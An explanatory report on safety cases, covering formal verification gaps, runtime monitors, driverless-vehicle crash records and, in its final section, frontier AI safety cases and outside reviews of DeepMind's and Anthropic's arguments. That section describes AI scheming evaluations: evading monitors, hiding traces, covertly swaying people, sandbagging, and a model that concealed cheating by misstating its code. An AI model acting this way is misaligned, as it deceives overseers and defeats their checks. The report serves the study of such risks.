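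In a safety case, the settings that a proof depends on belong in a context node next to it. Otherwise an engineer who later fits a faster processor, or has it handle several images at once, may not realise that the proof no longer applies.

### Five gaps and how much each one matters

These failures fall into five groups, depending on where the proof stopped protecting the system.

| Gap | Real case |
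|---|---|
| Wrong specification | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to ignore duplicate requests, so a server that carried them out twice would still pass |
| Model unlike the world | CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor left out a size limit; the next tool in the chain rejected the faulty code |
| Unproved interface | Verdi's connecting code expected each request to arrive in one piece, and the server crashed when one arrived in parts |
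| Faulty tool | IronFleet's build program overlooked crashes of the prover, and then reported any program as verified |
| Changed environment | The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software from the slower Ariane 4, and a speed value became too large for it to convert |

The 1996 Ariane 5 accident involved no formal proof. None of the studies above followed a verified system into a new setting, so they provide no real example of this gap. IronFleet's developers did not regard the missing requirement as a bug, because they defined the guarantee differently. That difference is itself a problem, since other engineers might rely on the proof without knowing which definition it used.

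An assessor who wants to turn a proof into a probability of imperfection must decide how much doubt to assign to each gap. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, ranks the hazards from personal experience. He leaves mistaken requirements out of the calculation because they would undermine the whole safety case, not only the proof. He ranks mistakes in formalizing the requirements, design or assumptions first among the remaining hazards. Incomplete verification, including any gap between the verified design and the code that runs, comes second, and a faulty prover is "a distant third".

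For a component with a target of one in 10,000, Rushby suggests allowing one in 100,000 for the prover and dividing most of the rest between the first two hazards. He believes careful challenges to the formal statements could reduce doubt about them to around one in 10,000, and that testing could do the same for incompleteness. Those two figures add up to more than the target, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

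The 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found suggest a different order from Rushby's, with 11 at interfaces, three in tools and two in specifications. Sixteen bugs are too few to establish the order, and specification errors may be harder to find. The evidence on neural network verifiers is harder to reconcile with Rushby's ranking. Even the winner of the 2026 competition had roughly one incorrect or unsupported result per 3,000 solved problems, about 30 times the rate that Rushby's allowance for the prover would permit. The competition problems are deliberately difficult, and Rushby was considering mature theorem provers with small or independently checked cores. Still, an assessor should not give a neural network verifier the same allowance without separate evidence.

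The record of past proofs is also much too short to support a probability of one in 10,000 directly. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol errors in three systems. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next such system has one is therefore one in five. Reducing that chance to one in 10,000 would take 9,998 systems without a protocol error, so for now any figure that small depends on judgement.

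### Testing the specification and the assumptions

Engineers can look for mistakes in a specification by trying to prove things about it. Rushby recommends writing down statements that should follow from the specification and others that should not, then using a prover to check both. He reports that when researchers used machine analysis on specifications that people had previously checked only by eye, most had flaws. Other people also found mistakes in several of Rushby's own specifications, though none of these made the theorems false.

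A second method is to break the program on purpose and see whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's protection against duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the prover accepted the result. They then built a tool that makes such changes at random. It took 18 to 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function, to find the same weakness. The shuttle's engineers could do this by making the controller brake a second late. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't properly limit the delay.

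Testing can also check the assumptions the proved code relies on about its surroundings. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It concentrates on the connecting code and leaves out the proved parts, so there is much less code to test. But they designed the toolkit after finding those bugs, so it would probably catch a smaller share of unknown ones. It also misses the crash caused by lack of memory.

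For the shuttle, the equivalent tests would measure the brakes, delay the detector's messages and send the controller slightly wrong distances. Rushby suggests going further and testing the whole system thoroughly, even after a comprehensive proof. He also suggests generating tests from the formal specification to check that the running code matches it. These tests can find translation errors, but they inherit any mistake in the specification, as in the two-legged argument.

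### Using a second prover

If a prover has a bug, a different prover may not have the same one. Yang and colleagues' experience with compilers supports this. They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a test program, although earlier experiments on diverse software had found many shared errors. They suggest that the compilers' internal designs differ enough to make their bugs different.

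A second verifier may repeat the first one's errors if the two share code. Two of the verifiers that failed Zhou and colleagues' test, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, reported false proofs for the same networks because both used the same software library. The library treated two settings of a network layer as always equal, and gave wrong results without a warning when they differed. Its developers have since fixed the error. An engineer who had used one verifier to check the other would have mistaken the shared error for independent confirmation. The safety case therefore needs to list the libraries that each verifier uses.

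Engineers can also have the prover write out its reasoning, so that a small separate program can check each step. Rushby describes HOL Light, a theorem prover whose core is only about 400 lines long and has a soundness proof of its own. Some neural network verifiers can produce checkable proofs, but most cannot. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs in the competition is a longer-term goal.

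Writing a second verifier has become easier. Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded" (written largely by prompting an AI model), came second in the 2026 competition, and the organisers listed no incorrect results for it.

A second prover helps only with errors caused by faulty tools. If both provers use the wrong specification, or both treat a floating-point network as a formula over real numbers, they can produce the same incorrect result about the vehicle. All ten of Szász and colleagues' set-ups failed on the same two networks.

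### Monitors that check a proof's assumptions

Testing before deployment can't show that an assumption that may change, such as a dry road, will still hold during operation. Engineers can add a run-time monitor to check such assumptions while the vehicle is operating. A simple monitor outputs only yes or no, but sensors are often too noisy for such a definite result.

Ruchkin et al. (2022) developed CoCo, a probabilistic method for monitoring the assumptions behind a safety guarantee. Engineers first write a logical formula stating which assumptions are enough to guarantee safety. They then build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it currently holds. The monitors should be calibrated, meaning that when one outputs 90%, the assumption holds about 90% of the time. CoCo uses one of five functions to combine the estimates into a single level of confidence in the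 guarantee.

The choice of function matters here too, because an average can hide one weak assumption just as it can hide one weak subclaim. If rain cut the shuttle's figure for braking to 10%, while delay stayed at 99% and distance at 98%, the product would be about 10% but a plain average would be 69%. Ruchkin et al. prove bounds on calibration error for both the product and a weighted average, but on conservatism only for the product.

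They tested the method on two systems with neural network controllers: an underwater vehicle and a car climbing a hill, which is a standard test problem. The combined monitors predicted safety violations better than any single monitor. This is encouraging, but the test was small, and the monitors are calibrated only for conditions like those in the data used to build them.

Some assumptions are also hard to check before the system depends on them. The shuttle can measure its braking rate during ordinary stops, but a gentle stop at 1 m/s² doesn't show whether the road would allow 4 m/s². The monitor has to rely on indirect signs, such as rain sensor readings or temperature, and someone has to measure how well those signs predict the available grip. A monitor for the distance assumption needs its own sensor, as the emergency brake does.

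### Updating the safety case in operation

When a monitor reports that an assumption no longer holds, the vehicle can stop, or it can check whether a different configuration would still be safe. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) proposes ENTRUST, a method for the second option. Before deployment, engineers verify the software that changes the configuration and write a GSN argument with some parts left blank. During operation, the software verifies each new configuration before using it and fills in the blanks with the results.

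One example is an underwater vehicle that collects ocean measurements. It must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels, and its sensors must use no more than 120 joules over that distance. If a sensor slows down or fails, the software looks for a new combination of speed and active sensors that meets both limits. If it can't find one within two seconds, the vehicle stops and waits. This fallback keeps the vehicle from continuing while relying on an argument that no longer applies.

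Calinescu and colleagues built proof-of-concept versions for this vehicle and for a currency trading service. Their method assumes that the underlying system and its requirements are correct, so it addresses changes in the environment but not a wrong specification. The updates are also fully automatic, so a regulator can't review each new argument before the vehicle acts on it and would have to approve the general pattern and the checking software in advance.

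For the shuttle, part of the update is a simple calculation. If rain reduces braking to 2.5 m/s², the shuttle can still stop within 18 m at speeds up to about 8.3 m/s. The software could lower the speed limit, rerun the proof with the new values and replace the old result in the safety case within seconds. It can't replace the detector test as quickly. That test covered only dry roads, so the shuttle should still stop driving when it rains, even though its braking proof is up to date.

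## What road records and published safety cases of automated vehicles show

Unlike the invented campus shuttle, driverless taxis and trucks already use public roads in the United States. Their crash records cover failures of the whole vehicle, whether the cause is perception, the driving software or an assumption behind a proof. The largest fleet's records are now long enough to answer some questions that seemed unanswerable ten years ago.

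### How many miles a comparison needs

RAND's figure of 275 million miles without a death dates from 2016. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, treated miles as independent trials, like the demands in the shuttle detector's test. To show with confidence C that the failure rate per mile is no higher than F, a vehicle must then drive

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

miles without a failure. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to reach 275 million.

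This is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate. If the vehicles were 20% safer than human drivers, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it, and if they were 5% safer, they would need 215 billion.

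Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before releasing their vehicles, and also recommended simulation, mathematical modelling and pilot schemes. One objection is that their calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had reanalysed the problem points out that nobody would build such a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence in its safety beforehand. Conservative Bayesian inference takes that confidence into account.

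### What the crash records show

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It reports that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
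|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation that treats the human figures as exact, so they cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the human figures. The last row depends on police reports. If Waymo can't obtain one in time, it marks the severity of the crash as unknown, and three such crashes that turned out to be serious would double Waymo's count in that row.

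Automated vehicle companies had to report even trivial contacts to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, while human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. To build its human benchmark, Waymo starts from police records for the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It then raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly less favorable to Waymo.

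In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, used a different method. They read descriptions of 736 crashes reported between 2021 and 2024, involving several companies, and kept the 159 for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo vehicles with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

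The two studies find similar reductions in injury crashes but use very different crash rates. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo's benchmark concentrates on the busier districts and adds unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues cover the whole urban area and don't add unreported crashes. They also count fewer of Waymo's own crashes. Comparing Waymo's figure for its own crash rate with Teoh and colleagues' human rate would give a reduction of only about 47% in San Francisco. That comparison would be unfair, but it shows that the benchmark needs as much scrutiny as the vehicle.

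Rates estimated from smaller groups of crashes are much less certain. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a rate 3% higher than for human drivers, based on two crashes. For crashes involving cyclists, the rate was 19% higher, with an interval from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's longer record now shows 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists.

About half the Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample were empty, so fewer people could be injured in them. This explains some of the reduction in injuries but not the similar reduction in airbag deployments, because the airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

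The reduction in crashes also varies by type. A peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes is smaller, at 48% in the latest figures, and these crashes now account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo vehicles seldom ran into the vehicle ahead, and that other drivers hit them from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers, though the interval for that figure includes no difference.

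Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for calculations like these. Teoh and colleagues judged 41 driverless crashes involving Cruise, which General Motors owned, as possibly reportable to police, but a crash rate can't be calculated without Cruise's mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies with that of human drivers, a method that doesn't require mileage but can't show how often crashes occur. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the results evidence of greater safety "on a limited scale" and the federal data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

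### Deaths and software releases

Waymo's fleet has now driven almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, but their test also requires that no one has died. Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

According to the IIHS figures, drivers in the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 1.1 fatal crashes. They produced none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number is about six, and the usual test would show a difference only if Waymo had been involved in no more than one.

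These miles also span many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the record would leave too few crashes to compare, and argues that researchers have long pooled data on emergency braking systems from different manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for judging what the fleet has done so far, but the pooled record is weaker evidence about the next release, which may have a fault that earlier versions did not.

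Suppose Waymo drives three million miles a week, all on one software release. To show with 95% confidence that its rate of serious-injury crashes is below the human rate, that release would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash, which would take about five weeks. For fatal crashes, it would need about 136 million miles, or about 45 weeks. A developer that updates its software every few weeks will therefore never have a statistically useful fatality record for the version it is running. It can count miles driven on earlier versions only if it has other grounds for believing that the update did not make the vehicle less safe.

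### Waymo's release criteria

Those grounds have to come from the company's safety case. Waymo's standard is "absence of unreasonable risk", which is similar to a phrase that *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) traces to existing car safety standards. *Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's general approach. The most specific account is *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), which sets out twelve criteria for approving a release.

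Several of the criteria rely on simulation. In collision avoidance testing, other road users cause a conflict, and Waymo compares its software's response with that of a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. The software must reach a minimum score in each group of scenarios. For another criterion, Waymo predicts collisions per million miles at each level of severity, using real collisions and near misses together with simulations of how they could have turned out. It then compares the predicted rates with those of human drivers.

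Other criteria depend more on engineering process. Engineers identify hazards, write requirements to control them and define a measurable check that the vehicle must pass for each requirement. The check could be a proof, but doesn't have to be. For traffic law, they translate the rules into testable requirements, then compare the predicted rate of violations with a target. Cybersecurity and needless stops in traffic have separate criteria.

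Favarò and colleagues don't calculate a total risk because, they write, adding up risks from such different sources into one figure "is not currently achievable". Reviewers instead combine numerical and qualitative results by judgement, so an outsider can't repeat the decision, especially as the paper leaves out the targets. Bloomfield and Rushby address the same problem of combining results with their rules for confidence. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure, and refer readers to other Waymo papers for some of the methods of setting targets.

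Waymo also uses the term safety case unusually, to mean the argument that its "Safety Framework" works. The framework is the set of methods and decisions by which Waymo approves each release. The claim that a particular release is safe therefore depends on both the framework being sound and the release passing it. If the framework has no check for some hazard, every release can pass while the hazard remains. Waymo describes the crash record as a test of the framework after deployment.

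Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment.

### Aurora's safety case

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, comes closer to the GSN arguments described earlier. Its framework combines GSN with ordinary prose, as Lieu (2021) explained in a presentation for the company. The top goal is that Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora divides this into five goals:

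- the vehicle is safe in normal operation
- it is safe when something fails
- the company finds and corrects safety problems
- the vehicle is safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events
- the organisation is trustworthy

Engineers select the claims from this framework that apply to a particular use. Aurora (2022) gives about 200 claims for driving with a human operator on board, almost 500 for driving without one, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and run. Each claim goes to a team that must supply evidence, such as performance reports, operator training and incident procedures. Aurora distinguishes evidence about the product from evidence that the company produced it rigorously. A board of senior leaders and executives then approves the case, restricts the operation or postpones it.

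Aurora committed to closing its safety case before launching driverless trucks, and reported that the case was 97% closed at the end of October 2024. That figure measures progress on the case, not confidence in the trucks' safety. If the case still had about 500 claims, roughly 15 were open, and the risk depended on which ones. Even a closed case means only that the company has accepted the evidence for every claim.

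Outsiders can see the top four levels of the framework but not the evidence, which is at lower levels. In early 2026 Aurora hired the safety company Edge Case to audit its safety case. Edge Case examined the argument's structure and claims, and Aurora presents the audit as confirmation of its approach. A well-organised argument can still rest on weak evidence, as the parking system's failed scenarios showed. Aurora has also helped write industry guidance on the lowest-level claims. Companies can follow this guidance whether they use GSN or Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

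Waymo and Aurora do not publish enough to show what share of either safety case rests on proof, simulation, road testing or process. All the criteria and claims described above could be met without formal proof. The main published numbers are for crashes after deployment, and they cover only Waymo.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times that Waymo vehicles had illegally passed its stopped buses. At least five of these happened after Waymo had updated its software to correct the problem. In December 2025 the company issued a safety recall for 3,067 vehicles, which it carried out by updating their software.

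Nobody reported an injury from these violations, so they don't affect the injury statistics. Waymo's record in Austin to June 2026 shows 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and no crash recorded as causing serious injury. Injury crash rates reflect dangerous behavior only after it has hurt someone, and for behavior around children and buses, that might take years.

A formal proof could have caught some versions of this fault. Engineers could prove that, in every modelled situation, once the perception system reports a bus with active signals, the driving software will not let the vehicle pass until the signals stop. This would rule out a planner that stops correctly and then sets off too soon. The proof would not help if the cameras missed the lights. Waymo's vehicles can also ask a remote worker for information about an unusual scene, and the proof would have to assume that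 the answer was right. Proving that the vehicle keeps the following distance required by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would not have been enough, because a vehicle can keep a safe distance from everything ahead while illegally passing a bus.

Testing was probably the better way to find it. If a vehicle wrongly passes one stopped bus in 100, about 300 representative encounters give a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. That is far fewer than the number of miles needed to study deaths, but general driving includes few encounters with stopped buses, and almost none during the school holidays. Waymo's criterion for traffic law allows this kind of test because it can measure success per encounter instead of per mile. The violations suggest that either the scenarios or the target was inadequate, and neither is public.

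The violations after the first update also show why a fix needs its own test. The new software may handle every recorded failure in replay but still fail when the next bus is at a different angle or partly hidden by a van.

### A safe stop that wasn't safe

In Cruise's best-known crash, in San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise vehicle then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath. Teoh and colleagues write that this probably added to her injuries. Cruise ended its driverless service that month.

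Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and responded as its designers intended for one. If engineers had proved that the vehicle always leaves the traffic lane after a side impact, the proof would have been correct but would not have changed the outcome. The missing requirement was to stay still whenever a person might be under the car, and the vehicle would also have needed a way to detect that.

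Ordinary road testing had almost no chance of revealing the fault, because only a rare kind of crash triggers it. A test on a closed track with a dummy would have revealed it quickly, but only if someone had thought of the situation first. The most promising method was therefore hazard analysis, in which engineers ask how each planned response could do harm. They could then have used a proof or a test to check that the system met the resulting requirement.

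### What the rules require

Current rules ask developers to justify safety with several kinds of evidence, but they leave the method of combining that evidence largely open.

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, and its third edition came out in 2023. It calls for a safety case and lists many topics the case must address, from perception and machine learning to maintenance. It doesn't prescribe a notation, a number of test miles or a pass mark for the whole vehicle. A developer may use proof, simulation and road tests together, provided the argument explains why they are enough. Companies generally follow the standard by choice.

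The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 goes further by making a safety case part of official approval. Under the governing treaty, new regulations take effect at least six months after the UN notifies member countries, so this one could not yet be in force at the start of December 2026. The regulation gives authorities several kinds of evidence to compare, but no formula for what to conclude when, for example, a proof is strong but the road trials are short.

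Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter comparison than Waymo's, because the average in a crash database includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. No one has good mileage figures for careful drivers alone, so developers may have to rely on simulated models of them. The Act leaves the technical evidence requirements to later rules, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027, with pilot services earlier.

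Aviation regulators have given more detailed guidance on machine learning. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA asks developers to define the operating conditions precisely, show that their data represent those conditions, and verify both the trained model and the version installed on the aircraft. It accepts formal methods as one way to check properties such as stability under small input changes. In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications based on this work.

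The concept paper's requirements would reveal several of the mismatches described earlier, such as testing the wrong version of a detector. But an applicant who has proved that a network is stable and tested it on 10,000 representative images still has to decide how much confidence the two results together justify.

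## What frontier AI safety cases rest on, and what outside reviewers found

Vehicle developers can prove some properties of a braking controller even if they can only test the detector. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, have no comparable component. A model that writes code, answers questions and operates other software has no complete specification to prove it against. Developers base their safety arguments almost entirely on tests, called evaluations, and on reasoning about what the results mean for real use.

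### How safety cases reached frontier AI

Two papers from 2024 introduced safety cases to frontier AI. Clymer and colleagues presented them as a method that six British industries already used. Buhl and colleagues took their definition from the UK Ministry of Defence and wrote that it was still largely unclear what a frontier AI safety case would look like. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, made safety cases part of its research agenda the same year, and its researchers have since published templates. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find the influence of the two 2024 papers in the *International AI Safety Report* and in the safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

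*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes three kinds of argument a developer can make. An inability argument claims that the model cannot cause the harm. A control argument claims that safeguards stop the model from causing the harm, though it may be capable of it. A trustworthiness argument claims that the model could cause the harm but can be trusted not to. A developer who can show inability doesn't have to show that the model has good goals, which is much harder to test, but the inability argument holds only until the model becomes capable of the harm.

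DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, and the company assesses a model against them before releasing it to outside users. Version 3.0, from September 2025, describes its approach to misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as exploratory. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates misalignment risk as low, one step higher than the 2025 report, and divides its argument into eight main claims. The first is an inability claim, that Anthropic's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic lists as a limitation that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

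### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind published a more compact argument in Phuong and colleagues' *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. The paper describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming when DeepMind uses it internally.

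One branch of the argument is that, to scheme successfully, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least basic situational awareness. A model has situational awareness if it knows facts about language models and the setting it runs in, can use them to get things done, and looks for more such facts. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so, by analogy, a model under similar oversight would need similar stealth.

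The other branch is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. Lacking either would be enough, so the stealth tests and the awareness tests serve as two legs of the argument, like a proof and a test of the same software.

Five evaluations test stealth. In one, the model has to find an opportunity to break the rules, take it and remove the traces. In another, it has to word prohibited content so that a monitoring program misses it. The other three involve breaking rules over a long task, working around a pattern of oversight, and steering a person towards a bad decision without the person noticing. Eleven evaluations test situational awareness. In most, the model works on a Linux computer and can't finish its task unless it notices and changes something about its own set-up.

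Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly at removing traces and evading the monitor, and it did not reliably find the hidden limits in the awareness tests. The decision test results were less reassuring, since models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. Phuong and colleagues warn that the human scores they use for comparison "should be taken with a pinch of salt", and call their pass thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". They expect the safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months.

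### What six outside reviewers found

Waymo and Aurora keep most of their evidence private, but DeepMind published both its argument and its tests, so Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) could examine them in detail in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped develop. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft.

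The reviewers weighed each result as Assurance 2.0 prescribes, but gave their judgments in words rather than numbers because they considered numbers too subjective and the tests too closely related. For both stealth and situational awareness, they found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show the ability in DeepMind's tests. They found only weak support for the claim that matters for safety, that the model lacks the ability in real use.

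Only two of the five stealth tests, removing traces and evading the monitor, meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. A model might fail the third, a long task, because it plans badly, regardless of how good it is at concealment. The reviewers counted the other two as weak evidence against the claim.

Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model realises that it has to edit a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Suppose, generously, that the tests were a random sample of the situations in which awareness matters. If a model failed all eleven, we could say with 95% confidence that its success rate was below about 24%. If it failed three out of three, that limit would be about 63%.

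The tests also examine the model largely by itself. In use, it may have a memory, tools, access to company systems and a prompt that describes its surroundings. A model that could not have worked out where it was running may read it in the prompt. To show what was missing, the reviewers mapped the deployed system as eleven components, including the people who set tasks and review the output. DeepMind's evaluations test only one of the eleven.

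They challenged the other branch with two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases a damaging change that nobody had tried to hide got past ordinary oversight, so severe harm doesn't always require exceptional stealth.

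The examples weaken some versions of DeepMind's claim more than others. The top claim in its diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which covers accidents and open misbehaviour. The text usually limits the claim to scheming, and two accidents are weaker evidence against that version. Knight Capital's loss also falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion, about 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The reviewers had to set their own threshold because DeepMind's paper doesn't define severe harm.

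Their descriptions of how harm could happen at Google pose a more direct challenge. In one, a coding agent causes an outage without needing stealth or situational awareness. An engineer gives the agent broad access to systems close to live services. The agent changes a configuration along with some code, the automated checks pass, and a colleague approves the change without noticing the danger. Under normal variation in traffic, the new settings then bring down cloud services used by hospitals and airlines.

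DeepMind's published safety case includes no system model or structured hazard analysis, only an informal account of how a model might sabotage code, research or decisions. It also leaves "internal deployment" undefined. The term could mean DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Android, Chrome and Search. The reviewers say DeepMind may have analyses it did not publish.

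The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites DeepMind's safety case, but the reviewers could not tell whether the case had informed the decision to deploy the model or was a research exercise. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is a strict test for a research paper. They attributed its gaps to the state of the field and did not single out DeepMind.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

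Anthropic has given outside reviewers from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, more access than DeepMind gave Barrett and colleagues, though the amount varies. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic based its argument on four general claims:

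- its training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals
- its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment
- limits on the model's ability to reason in secret and carry out complex plans make ambitious harm very difficult under monitoring

METR agreed with three of these but was "uncertain" about the claim that the model could not hide its goals. That claim has the same role as the assumption that the shuttle's test oracle works. If the model can hide its goals, finding no evidence of them is much less reassuring.

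METR expected that models could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. It also objected that the main evidence for a limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself was a small survey of Anthropic staff. The evidence that the model could not disguise its reasoning was also limited, because Anthropic had not used strong methods, such as extra training, to bring out any hidden ability.

METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Like a vehicle's crash-free miles, this record is weak evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes.

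Private access changed some of METR's conclusions. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, which led METR to drop or downgrade some objections. Anthropic also disclosed that one test of the model's ability to carry out secret side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. This disclosure slightly reduced METR's concern about the model but led METR to expect more undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

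The terms of later reviews differed widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, but redacted nothing. METR, which reviewed another part of the same report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), saw extensive private data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

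Readers can't fully check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Barrett and colleagues could publish everything they examined, but they had no access to the deployed system.

Testing before a release can also be brief. METR (2026) ran five tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 over ten working days. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment or verify that it complied with Anthropic's thresholds.

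### How these tests differ from tests of a vehicle

The shuttle's braking goal sets a distance, so anyone can measure whether the shuttle stops in time. "Top human-level stealth" and "basic situational awareness" have no such measure, so reviewers can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a model has reached either threshold. Without a precise definition, there is also no claim to prove formally.

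The test oracle has a different weakness. The shuttle's test supports the claim only if the detector succeeds, but an inability test supports it only if the model fails. The model can also fail because of a broken tool, a badly worded prompt or sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it could). All three favour the developer's claim. Littlewood and Wright assumed that a faulty oracle never reports a failure, which they called conservative. That assumption is close to realistic for inability tests.

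Graders can be hard to check even when the model appears to be trying. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheats on programming tasks. When an automatic grader marked some solutions as cheating, peralice first suspected a bug in the grader, because the model's descriptions of its work seemed honest. On closer inspection, the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, which concealed what the solutions did.

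The two legs of DeepMind's argument can fail together. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assessor is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness. If the two judgements go wrong independently, the assessor can be 96% confident that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. But a model with situational awareness might recognise the stealth tests and fail them on purpose. If the two judgements are always wrong together, confidence stays at 80%. The assessor must also allow for doubt about whether severe harm requires both abilities.

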